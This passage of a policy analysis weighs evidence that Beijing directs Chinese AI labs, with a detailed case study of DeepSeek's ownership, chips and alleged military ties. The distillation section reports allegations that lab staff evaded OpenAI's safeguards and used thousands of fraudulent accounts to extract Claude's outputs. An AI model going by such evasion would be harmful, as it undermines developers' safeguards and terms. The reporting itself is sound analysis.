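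These sources are good evidence of what the leadership wants, and that it directs institutes the state set up. Johnson's evidence about private companies is thinner. He cites Alibaba's plan to make its Qwen models an "Android for the AI era", and an investment firm that recruited a Tsinghua professor to build a rival to DeepSeek. Both fit the Party's priorities, but they also look like ordinary attempts to make money, and American companies have made similar investments without a government five-year plan.

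Congressional documents often express the strong view by naming China or Beijing as the actor when the evidence is about companies or industry groups. Another 2026 report, from the House Select Committee on China, finds that "China bypasses AI chip export controls through the cloud". Its examples are companies: Alibaba reportedly trained models in Southeast Asian data centres, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly used about 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The committee also writes that Beijing has been open about why it imports chips, then quotes the vice-chairman of a semiconductor industry association. The headline of the November press release for the committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says China is trying to get American companies "addicted". The report finds that low cost, easy customisation and good performance are driving adoption, although it also calls open-weight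 distribution a deliberate state strategy.

Others make the weaker claim that Chinese companies are exposed to pressure. In a notice to American businesses, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese laws "may" compel Chinese employees of American firms in China to assist intelligence work. This warning helps test the stronger view, because if exposure to such laws were enough to make a company an agent of the Party, the Chinese offices of American companies would be agents too, and hardly anyone in Washington believes that.

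Remler's language is often close to the strong view, but he separates two ways Chinese AI could harm the United States. The first is direct use by the Party, for instance in weapons, surveillance or hacking, which he calls "state instrumentalization". The second is the spread of Chinese models and foreigners' dependence on them, which he thinks can serve the Party "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". A company that runs a DeepSeek model on its own machines sends no data to China, but the model keeps its political slant and is still easier to hijack with malicious instructions than American models. If manufacturers settle on Qwen as the standard model for phones and other devices, Alibaba gains influence over chip design, because it can choose which chipmakers to help.

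Beijing uses censorship rules to shape what Chinese AI models say without having to direct each firm. Its published 2023 rules require all Chinese developers' generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers filter training data and answers. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) describes a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen that repeated Beijing's preferred narratives and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. The rules can have this effect abroad without Beijing ordering Alibaba to influence Ugandans.

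Remler's point about dependence would hold even if every Chinese lab were independent of the state, so it is more robust than claims about secret orders. It is also less specific to China. In June 2026, an American order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5. Williams (2020), in *Beyond Huawei and TikTok*, separated the risks of a technology itself from those of China's system of government, and dependence on a foreign supplier involves both. Some forms of dependence give a government leverage only if it orders a company to act, and in those cases it still matters whether the company would obey.

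### From a possible order to an actual one

If the first four premises are true, Beijing could probably get a lab's help by asking for it, but they do not show that it has asked. Some American writing ignores this distinction. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, calls DeepSeek the latest tool in China's cyber-espionage toolkit, then cites terms of service that place the company under Chinese law. Those terms are a reason to think that Chinese agencies could demand users' data, but calling the company a tool of espionage calls for evidence that they have demanded it or that DeepSeek has offered it.

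The second possibility is easy to overlook. In June 2025 a State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025). The official said this went beyond access to its public models, but spoke anonymously, as NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* notes. If the claim is true, DeepSeek is more than merely exposed to pressure. But a willing helper does not need an order, so the claim is no evidence that Beijing can force a reluctant lab to do military work. (A later section examines the evidence on DeepSeek, including a House committee's 2025 report.)

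Whether the missing step matters depends on the decision. A military planner assessing what the PLA could use in a war can reasonably count Alibaba's models and engineers, because planners prepare for what a rival might do. A government department can reject a supplier on the same grounds. The 2012 House inquiry into Huawei and ZTE, for example, warned that Chinese law appeared to oblige the companies to cooperate with the state, but did not establish that they had breached American security. But a diplomat who accuses Beijing of ordering a lab to train a forbidden model needs evidence of that order, as a court would.

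The best evidence that a Chinese lab acts for the state would be a document, intercepted message or witness showing that it was instructed to do something, and by whom. Failing that, observers could look for conduct that costs a company money and makes little sense except as a service to the state. Publishing a model's weights is poor evidence because it attracts users. Diverting scarce chips from paying customers to an unpaid military project would be much stronger evidence. If several rival labs changed strategy at the same time, soon after meeting officials, that would also suggest an instruction, unless a change in the market had affected them all. A military contract is weaker evidence, since companies sell to armies for profit.

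Some American allegations concern particular acts. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo, based on declassified intelligence, which alleged that Alibaba gave customers' payment records and other data to the PLA. The memo also accused Alibaba employees of telling the PLA about unpatched software flaws. If true, these allegations would be far better evidence than a statute, but Alibaba denied them, and Asia Times' summary of the report does not identify who, if anyone, ordered the help.

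The US government may know more than it has published. The House committees' November report has an annex on the Chinese lab Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, as well as a classified annex. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the report also drew on classified briefings. Members of Congress who have seen this material may have good grounds for the strong view, but outside researchers cannot check those grounds.

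## Competing Western accounts of Beijing's leverage

Most researchers who work from public records doubt that Chinese labs simply carry out orders, but they don't think the labs are independent either. They generally accept that a company would struggle to refuse a direct legal demand. They disagree about the rest of the time, when companies still seem to do much of what Beijing wants even though officials have demanded nothing.

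### Party-state capitalism

Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2023) argue in *The State and Capitalism in China* that the government used to own companies mainly to build wealth, but since the late 2000s has intervened in the economy mainly to keep the Party in power. Under what they call "party-state capitalism", this intervention extends well beyond the companies the government owns.

In this account, Beijing built its leverage over private firms by reacting to events, not by following a master plan. The 2008 financial crisis, unrest in Tibet and Xinjiang, and Edward Snowden's revelation that American spies had broken into Huawei's servers alarmed Chinese leaders. They responded with Party branches in private firms, state investment funds and golden shares. They also left the meaning of private ownership vague. Because owners cannot tell how far the state's claims extend, they have good reason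 to be cautious and stay close to officials.

During the 2015 stock market crash, state funds bought more than 1.3 trillion yuan of shares between June and September, and at the peak they held stakes in half of all listed companies. A year later the *People's Daily* bought 1% of a Beijing internet company and installed a director who could veto its content. These cases are good evidence that the Party can quickly gain stakes and board seats in private companies when it feels threatened, but weaker evidence of how it uses them. Pearson and colleagues concede that the Party's influence on companies' actual decisions is hard to detect.

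They also describe private companies' leverage over the government, which needs them for jobs and growth. China Minsheng Investment Group, a private fund that the prime minister had publicly backed, ran up more than $45 billion of debt within five years, and the central government had to rescue it. A good deal of conflict over money is therefore consistent with this account. It would be much less plausible if large companies regularly defied the Party on security matters and went unpunished.

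### The state as investor, regulator and buyer

In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) study 15 companies that the science ministry named AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019. They divide the state's dealings with these companies into three roles.

The state usually holds a small stake in an AI firm or none, and the founders run the business. The state's influence as an investor comes through board seats and founders' political ties. For example, the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile nominates a director to the strategy committee of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company.

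China's central government regulates by setting goals, and local governments pay companies to pursue them and often relax the rules. Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis commercially in 2022, when China had no national law on who was liable for a crash. Shaanxi province let the retailer JD.com test delivery drones in 2017, before the national aviation authority had approved them. Companies also help write the rules. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on a national advisory body to propose policies on self-driving cars.

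Cheng and Lim's most original evidence concerns the state as a buyer. They read some police contracts with Chinese AI companies and found rules against the companies keeping the data. Yitu, which supplied facial recognition to a railway police bureau, had to hand over its custom source code and delete the bureau's data. Huawei faced a penalty of 30% of the contract's value if it kept data from a cloud project in Sichuan. These rules contradict what some economists think, which is that Chinese AI companies improve their products with surveillance data they get through police contracts.

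A contract shows what a company agreed to, not what it did, and Cheng and Lim acknowledge that some firms may have undisclosed arrangements. If these were common, the argument about data would fail. The sample also represents the newest labs poorly. It includes Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent but not DeepSeek or Moonshot, and several of the 15 firms mainly sell cameras, phones, insurance or the like. The local cases are also limited because Wuhan wanted driverless taxis, so its leniency is weak evidence of how it would treat a company that Beijing wanted to restrain.

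### Permits and subsidies

*The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) argues that officials seldom need to give orders, because permits and prices already push companies towards what Beijing wants.

The Cyberspace Administration issues permits by registering generative AI services. Applicants submit a self-assessment of more than 100 pages covering the origin of their training data and tests for 31 safety risks. By the end of 2025, 748 services had registered. Local subsidies lower the price of computing. Yizhuang, a development zone in Beijing, refunds 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese AI chips and 30% if it uses others. A lab that builds its software around the cheaper chips finds it expensive to switch.

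Sun sees the blocked sale of Manus as an example of the threat that accompanies Beijing's rewards. Manus depended on the Chinese state less than almost any of its peers because it ran on American models and served customers around the world, but it still could not escape Beijing's control. He also thinks American export controls strengthen Beijing's leverage. When foreign chips are scarce, labs rely more on subsidised Chinese ones and have more reason to please officials. He accepts that this would stop working if Chinese chips became too weak to train competitive models.

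Registration is powerful because a company cannot legally offer a chatbot in China without it. The subsidies look too small to steer the biggest companies. Shenzhen's first batch of computing vouchers gave about 40 firms nearly 200 million yuan in total, or roughly $700,000 each. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, according to Chan's testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). A voucher might determine which chips a start-up rents, but it would hardly change Alibaba's plans. One way to test Sun's account would be to compare labs that take subsidies with labs that don't. If both groups chose the same chips and research, the subsidies would explain little about those choices.

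### The state as a platform company

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *China scaling AI like platform company*, compare the Chinese government to a business that runs a marketplace. Apple decides which apps its store carries and on what terms, but other companies write most of the apps. Similarly, Beijing sets the terms of an industry and lets private firms compete. It cares more about the strength of the whole industry than about any one firm's profits, which would explain how China came to dominate solar panels while many of its manufacturers lost money.

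On the Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, Angela Zhang, a law professor, and Alex Yang, a management scholar, say the government's job is to grow, govern and guard markets. It grows a market by attracting the first buyers, as Beijing did with special licence plates for electric cars. It governs the market through standards and guards it by stopping valuable companies from leaving, as it did with Manus.

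In AI, the account mostly concerns the supply chain. In The Wire China, Zhang interprets a state fund's planned investment in DeepSeek as a way to fit the lab's models to Chinese chips, which would raise demand for those chips. There is good evidence of coordination among chipmakers. Chan testified that Huawei leads a network of chip factories and equipment makers, some of them with government support. MERICS, a German think tank, reports that the government is paying data centres to switch to local chips while allowing some controlled use of foreign ones. There is much less evidence that anyone coordinates what the labs train.

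The platform account is also hard to disprove. Zhang and Yang regard excessive competition as partly deliberate and the government's later efforts to calm it as good management. If both count as design, few outcomes could contradict the theory. Data centres are a better test, because Beijing does not seem to have wanted the outcome. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer describes local governments that built data centres with little regard for demand or power supply. Central planners are now trying to regain control over where new ones go.

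### Price wars and rival provinces

In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, Lin (2026), a former CIA analyst, argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. Lin describes companies that undercut each other until nobody makes money. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Labs also poach each other's researchers. More than 30 provincial governments back their own favourites, and Anhui's AI plan gives competition with other regions as its reason for investing. Lin argues that labs published their models' weights because it was one of the few ways to survive, not because the government required it.

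Companies can also refuse government requests that conflict with their own interests. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, gives an example in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. The government wanted to combine companies' data on individuals into a national credit-scoring system, but Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over their customers' loan records. Ding complains that many China watchers read an article about Party committees and then stop thinking about whether companies can resist.

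Still, winning an argument with a ministry does not protect a company from the leadership. Regulators later blocked a $39 billion share sale by Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and forced it to restructure, although nothing shows that the dispute over loan records was the cause. Lin himself reports that Beijing now stops Chinese companies from buying advanced American chips that they could legally import. Labs short of computing power would presumably want those chips, so the restriction is strong evidence against the view that the market alone explains their behaviour. Lin does not hold that view, and he expects the state to draw in the most successful founders eventually.

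### Plans are not results

American claims about central direction often rest on Chinese planning documents, as Johnson's did in his article for the Jamestown Foundation. Ding has criticised this use of plans for years. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a 2023 interview, he recalls that many Western observers took the ambition to lead in Beijing's 2017 national AI plan as proof that China was already a leader. They also assumed a unified effort, although ministries, local governments and companies had conflicting interests.

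Ding's doubts in that interview about the quality of Chinese models are out of date, but his point about plans does not depend on them. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), he distinguishes inventing a technology from getting ordinary businesses to use it, and argues that China is much worse at the second. More recent figures are consistent with this. Schaefer cites a Chinese state think tank's estimate that about 28% of organisations in China use cloud computing, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

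Beijing's AI plans do matter. DigiChina's 2017 expert commentary *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* likened the national plan to a "Santa's list" and noted that some phrases were there only to placate parts of the bureaucracy, but it also warned that leaders had put real political capital into the document. The Jamestown Foundation's *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* describes central documents as signals. Soon after Beijing published a plan in 2025 to spread AI through the economy, the national energy regulator issued its own version.

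A Chinese government plan is decent evidence of what officials will be rewarded for, but much weaker evidence of what companies will do. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) of the government's 2025 plan advises American policymakers to mostly ignore the rhetoric and look at what China can achieve, partly because its AI companies are short of private investment. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents, points out in the DigiChina collection that the newest five-year plan promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach in state-funded projects.

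### If Beijing ordered labs to stop

This table lists predictions of what would happen if the central leadership ordered every lab to stop a profitable kind of training, such as training AI agents to work for days without supervision. None of these researchers discusses such an order, so the predictions are inferences from the mechanisms they describe.

| Account | Who would stop, and how fast | What local governments would do |
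|---|---|---|
| Simple command | Every lab, within days | Enforce the order as written |
| Party-state capitalism | The largest labs within days, if leaders call it a security matter; smaller ones later | Join the campaign, but protect firms whose failure would be costly |
| Investor, regulator and buyer | Most labs would stop visible work quickly and bargain over the rest for months | Interpret the order loosely for favoured firms |
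| Permits and subsidies | Labs that need subsidised chips, within weeks; richer labs once officials threaten their permits | Compete to be stricter than Beijing asked |
| Platform state | Labs that rely on state-backed computing, quickly; others as funding and standards change | Move subsidies to permitted work |
| Market | Most labs in public; some would continue secretly or abroad because they expect rivals to | Shield local champions |

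Almost every account predicts that the big labs would quickly announce that they had stopped the training, so a foreign observer would learn very little from a wave of announcements. The observer would learn more from finding out, six months later, whether any lab had resumed the training in secret, moved it to a data centre in Southeast Asia or obtained an exemption.

Chinese companies have promptly obeyed Beijing before, at great cost. According to the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy, the government wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry, worth tens of billions of dollars, during its crackdown of 2020–2022. TAL Education, one of the biggest tutoring companies, lost its main business despite being one of Cheng and Lim's national champions. But according to the same history, leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind.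 They cracked down when they thought China had caught up in AI, then eased off after ChatGPT appeared. If a ban on training risked leaving Chinese labs further behind American ones, leaders might never issue it, or might enforce it half-heartedly.

The accounts disagree most about local governments. Sun compares the rush to subsidise AI with the zero-Covid campaign, when cities imposed harsher restrictions than Beijing had asked for. Cheng and Lim's cases and Lin's description of rival provinces suggest that local officials would instead protect companies that bring investment and prestige.

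Both patterns could hold, because local officials respond to what their superiors can see. A Covid outbreak was hard to hide and could end a career, so officials had reason to overreact. They have less reason to stop a training run, since it is easy to hide inside a data centre and stopping it would lose the city a successful company. Local governments would probably be strict about public services and lax about work that nobody outside the lab could observe. If so, Beijing would need its own means of inspecting labs.

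### Facts and definitions

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could learn how often Party representatives overrule managers, how much of a lab's computing depends on state support, and whether companies secretly keep government data. They could also check whether local officials enforce rules that hurt the local companies they favor.

Other disputes are about what counts as control. Pearson and colleagues see golden shares as a tool of political control, while Cheng and Lim call the state a non-controlling shareholder. They may not disagree about any fact, since a director who can veto news content has power over that content and perhaps none over research.

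The labs Sun describes raise a similar problem. Suppose a lab buys Chinese chips because a subsidy makes them cheaper. Beijing has changed the lab's behaviour, so in one sense it has control. But if the lab is responding only to the price, officials who want it to act differently will have to change the subsidy and wait for the lab to respond. That could take months, which may be too slow for a government that has promised to halt dangerous training.

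The market account and the command account also conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different powers. Lin's evidence is about Beijing's power to direct the labs, but to keep a promise of restraint, Beijing would mainly need the power to stop them. Even if Lin is right that no ministry told the labs to publish their weights, Beijing might still be able to forbid it.

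## DeepSeek and the dispute over whether it is state-directed

American officials have accused DeepSeek of spying, helping the Chinese military and copying American models. Much of the evidence is public, but people disagree about what it proves. A state can own shares in a company, use a model the company gave away, do the company favours, or be able to threaten it. None of these means that officials choose what the company works on, and American writing about DeepSeek often doesn't distinguish between them.

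### A hedge fund's AI lab

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded and that trades using mathematical models. By 2021 High-Flyer managed about 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) and had put more than 1 billion yuan into two computing clusters, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*. High-Flyer may have invested another 3 billion yuan in DeepSeek, which Liang set up in the spring of 2023. DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026.

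The state recognised High-Flyer and DeepSeek early, but the favours it gave them were small and fairly ordinary. The science ministry certified a High-Flyer company as a "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and again in 2023, which made it eligible for tax breaks and other help. In 2020 the ministry certified 8,463 companies in Zhejiang province alone. DeepSeek's Beijing company was also one of 30 organisations chosen to draft a national data security standard. Jamestown Foundation found no evidence for internet users' suspicion that the state's Chinese Academy of Sciences was behind DeepSeek, which was based partly on the two having offices on the same Beijing street.

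On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering and that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best at a much lower price. Liang attended a meeting that day at which Premier Li Qiang took advice from outside experts, and a symposium with Xi Jinping in February. The first invitation came before R1's success, so officials must already have noticed the company. Such access protects a founder, because junior officials will hesitate to bother someone who has met Xi, but it also gives him more to lose by disappointing Xi. There is no public evidence that either leader gave Liang instructions.

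In March 2025 The Decoder reported that DeepSeek employees who worked on models had to hand in their passports, and that Zhejiang officials were screening potential investors before they could meet management. The passport rule is hard to interpret because nobody could confirm whether the company or the government had ordered it. Many companies worry about losing staff and secrets, so DeepSeek could have imposed the rule itself.

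The government's role was clearer a year later. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported that government agencies had begun requiring important AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. Fortune (2026) noted that Beijing had for years held the passports of academics and executives at state-owned companies, but that extending controls to private firms was new. If the reports are right, they are good evidence that the state can stop DeepSeek's engineers from leaving the country, but not that it tells them what to build. Needing permission to travel does, however, give those engineers a reason to stay on good terms with officials.

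### What the House committee alleged

In an April 2025 report, the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a profound threat to American security. It accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its chatbot's answers, copying American models, and using Nvidia chips that the United States restricts.

The data accusation attracted the most attention because of code in DeepSeek's login page. The cybersecurity company Feroot Security found that the code linked to the systems of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The committee concluded that the Chinese authorities might be able to reach American users' data this way, but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed how much data was involved. The Associated Press reported at the time that researchers who tested logins in North America saw no data going to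 China Mobile, though they could not rule it out for other users.

According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the authorities can demand it. The company is therefore exposed to pressure whether or not its login page contacts China Mobile. The committee did not show that any Chinese agency had asked for the data.

The evidence of censorship is stronger. Outside testers found that DeepSeek's model refused to answer or gave the official line on 1,156 politically sensitive questions, about 85% of those they asked. China's censorship rules shape what DeepSeek makes, but they let the company decide what abilities to give its models.

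The committee relied on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. The committee described tens of thousands of them as "currently" restricted, but Chinese companies could legally buy the A100, H800 and H20 until Washington restricted each in turn. Only the H100s would be hard to explain without smuggling or a foreign intermediary. Even proof of smuggling would not show that the state directed DeepSeek, because a company might break American law to get chips it wanted without any encouragement from Beijing.

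The committee also examined Chinese corporate filings and concluded that Liang controlled the company. It had to rely on looser links to connect him to the state, such as DeepSeek's location in a subsidised technology district and his university supervisor's research with military uses. By that standard, any founder who studied under a Pentagon-funded professor at Stanford would have ties to the American military. The committee nonetheless told readers to assume that DeepSeek's answers serve Beijing's strategic interests. That assumption is sensible for someone deciding which apps to allow on government phones, but the committee had not shown it to be true.

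### Military and police users

The anonymous State Department official who accused DeepSeek in June 2025 of willingly helping China's military also told Reuters that the company's name appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry. The official said DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

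The best public check on the procurement claim is Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from late October 2025. It covers six months of notices on a PLA procurement platform and identifies dozens of documents with explicit requests for tools based on DeepSeek's models. That is a small share of the several million notices the platform publishes in six months (about 25,000 a day), but most of those have nothing to do with AI, and the PLA presumably doesn't advertise its most sensitive purchases.

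Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a private Shanxi company that builds computers around Huawei chips and is eligible for classified work. Contractors like this can use DeepSeek's public model without the company's help, so the contracts are evidence that the state uses the model. Chinese military researchers also used Meta's public Llama model in 2024, and few people concluded that Meta worked for the PLA.

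Chinese military researchers also disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some at the National University of Defense Technology praised it for electronic warfare and estimated that it needed about 40% less energy to train than models of GPT-4's class. Experts at an army artillery academy thought R1 was too large for small drones. Another DeepSeek model, V3, sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other analysts worried that enemies could study and manipulate an open model. These sound like complaints from people adapting a product made for other customers. If DeepSeek were building models to the PLA's order, it would probably have made at least one version that fits on a small drone, although that version might well be secret.

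The police are also interested in DeepSeek, mainly for analysing surveillance video and case files. The Jamestown Foundation found that most of these projects were still pilots and that police mostly used DeepSeek to draft documents and do other basic tasks.

The State Department official's claim about technology services is more serious than any of this because it concerns DeepSeek's own conduct. A contract naming DeepSeek as the supplier would support the claim, as would testimony that its engineers had customised a model for a PLA institute. Nobody has published either, and neither would show that officials had ordered the work.

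### Distillation and "the thief crying thief"

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers send a stronger model many questions, collect its answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. Their model gains some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes contentious when a lab distils a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of service.

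OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data. DeepSeek's researchers denied part of this in documents published alongside a *Nature* paper in September 2025, saying that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which would contain text written by other companies' AI.

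On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, of "industrial-scale" campaigns against its Claude models in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, counting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives Anthropic's breakdown as over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek, or about 1% of the total. Even a small number of well-chosen exchanges can be valuable, and DeepSeek's were reportedly aimed at Claude's reasoning. Anthropic competes with all three labs, and outsiders cannot inspect its account records.

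The American government took up the accusation. Michael Kratsios's White House memo used the same phrase, "industrial-scale", and the State Department sent a cable about it to its posts abroad on April 24. The Chinese side called this "the thief crying thief", an idiom for a guilty person who accuses others.

The retort has some merit, but it doesn't refute the accusation, since the labs on both sides may have taken things they had no right to. American labs also trained their models on other people's work without asking, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Lichtenberg (2026) saw the accusation against the Chinese labs as part of a long argument over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

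The distillation dispute reveals little about whether DeepSeek acts for the state. The three accused companies compete with each other, and each had an obvious commercial reason to copy a better model cheaply. Anthropic's accusation is against the companies, not a ministry. The case for state direction would be stronger if there were signs that officials had coordinated the three labs or passed Claude's answers between them. The dispute does suggest that Beijing has little interest in stopping distillation. If Chinese officials regard the complaint as hypocrisy, they are unlikely to punish the labs, however much power they have over them.

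### V4 and Huawei's chips

In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which it had adapted to run on Huawei's chips. Beijing wants Chinese AI to depend less on Nvidia, so the move looked like a service to the state. The Financial Times had already reported in August 2025 that officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips after it released R1. The company tried to train its next model on them, ran into repeated technical problems, and went back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei's chips to run the model.

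Of everything reported about DeepSeek, this episode comes closest to state direction of its technical work. Officials wanted something that DeepSeek would probably not have chosen on technical grounds, and the company made a real attempt at it. But when the attempt failed, DeepSeek apparently went back to the American chips without being punished. It behaved more like a company trying to satisfy an important customer or patron than a government department following an order.

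DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to support Huawei's chips, because Nvidia's are scarce and expensive in China. During 2026 the price there of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times what it costs in most countries, according to Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The price rise was one reason DeepSeek doubled its second funding round, so the company evidently still wanted Nvidia's chips after V4.

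### Who bought into DeepSeek

DeepSeek closed two rounds of outside funding in 2026. The company register confirms the new shareholders, but the sums come from press reports because DeepSeek has not published them.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | June 2026 | October 2026; in the company register by November |
| Amount | About 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | About 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
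| Value of the company afterwards | Over $50 billion | About $92 billion |
| Largest investors | Liang, 20 billion yuan; Tencent, 10 billion; the battery maker CATL, 5 billion | Tencent and CATL, 10 billion yuan each; China Mobile and CITIC Securities, about 8 billion each |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |

Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang was the biggest investor in DeepSeek's first funding round. Before the round closed, there was speculation that a large state semiconductor fund would lead it. The other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They got no voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years unless the company listed its shares sooner.

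The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, was the one investor to get better terms. It bought its shares directly from DeepSeek, kept its votes and was free to sell, according to The Standard. Securities Times' *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) reported that the fund had invested about 1 billion yuan and that the register put its stake at 0.28% in July. These terms are a sign of the state's bargaining power, because Tencent paid ten times as much and got no votes. But with 0.28% of the votes, the fund cannot outvote other shareholders. Its stake would matter much more if it were a golden share with a veto or a board seat, but no report describes it as one.

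In July, Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had paused its second funding round after posts about a meeting spread online. According to the posts, which Bloomberg had not verified, Liang spoke at the meeting about China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its lag behind the United States. The round still went ahead and reached twice its original target.

This time the state was a much bigger investor, through China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life, the brokerage CITIC Securities and the investment bank CICC. In 2025, DeepSeek's login code had pointed to China Mobile's systems. But according to Guo (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, the investors again bought into a partnership without getting votes. A firm 99% owned by Liang manages the partnership, so he controls the shares they paid for.

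The headline figure of 27% is the state investors' share of the money in one round. That round bought only about 17% of DeepSeek, so their stake from it is just under 5% of the company, nearly all of it without votes. The national AI fund reportedly put in another 1 billion yuan. Judging by the register, it seems to have bought shares directly again. DeepSeek issued slightly more new shares than the partnership received, and the difference is worth about 1 billion yuan at the reported valuation. If it did buy directly, the fund now has roughly 0.4% of the votes. IT Home's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that Liang holds about 67% of DeepSeek directly and indirectly.

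The negotiations also suggest that the state does not run DeepSeek, since a state in control would hardly have had to choose between Liang's terms and no deal. Yang (2026) reports in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that some investors asked for better terms and learned that there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek vetted its investors and turned away at least one that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through this kind of structure.

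The state doesn't need shareholder votes, since it already has police, regulators and control over passports, so the new shares add little to its power. They give it some access to information, although investors reportedly received few documents about the company. They also give state-owned companies a financial reason to object if officials damage DeepSeek.

### Whether the answer changed between 2025 and 2026

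In early 2025 there was no good evidence that the state owned any of DeepSeek. By the end of 2026 the state owned a small part, though not enough to control the company.

The larger change is that officials now have more ways to put pressure on DeepSeek. Its researchers reportedly need permission to travel, and some of the largest state-owned companies are among its investors. It has also hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, and Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*, reports that it plans to file the papers by the end of 2026. A listing in China requires official approval, which regulators can delay or refuse. Like every Chinese company, DeepSeek was always exposed to the party-state, but it has more to lose in 2026 than when it was a hedge fund's research project.

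The public evidence that Beijing directs DeepSeek has hardly changed since April 2025. No one has published an order for DeepSeek to train, withhold or hand over a particular model, and the push towards Huawei's chips remains the best example of officials trying to steer its research. An American official who called DeepSeek state-directed in April 2025 was going beyond the public evidence, and the same claim would still go beyond it in December 2026. The case that Beijing could stop DeepSeek from doing something is now much stronger.

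Publication of model weights would be a good test of that. According to The Decoder, Liang told investors before the first funding round that he planned to keep building open-source models. If Beijing promised that Chinese labs would keep a dangerous model's weights private, it would have to overrule his announced plan, and foreigners could see whether the weights were published.

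## How state influence over Chinese technology firms is measured

Analysts can study one company's investors and contracts in detail, as they have with DeepSeek. To compare hundreds of companies, most count shares, investment deals, subsidies, contracts, Party ties or appearances on American blacklists. Nearly all of these measures record a connection between a company and the state. A government's promise of restraint depends on whether companies would obey orders they disliked, and very few studies have measured that.

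### Tracing shares through chains of owners

China's company register lists each company's immediate owners, which are often funds or other companies. To find the ultimate owners, researchers look up who owns each of these owners and multiply the stakes along the chain. They call the result look-through ownership.

Suppose a city government owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of an investment company, which owns 51% of an AI lab. The city's look-through share is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or 13.3%. If the lab paid out 100 million yuan in profits and each company passed on its share, the city would get about 13 million. But the city could still control the lab completely. It can choose the holding company's board, which decides how to vote the shares in the investment company, whose board then votes the shares in the lab. (This assumes that each share carries one vote and that a simple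 majority decides.)

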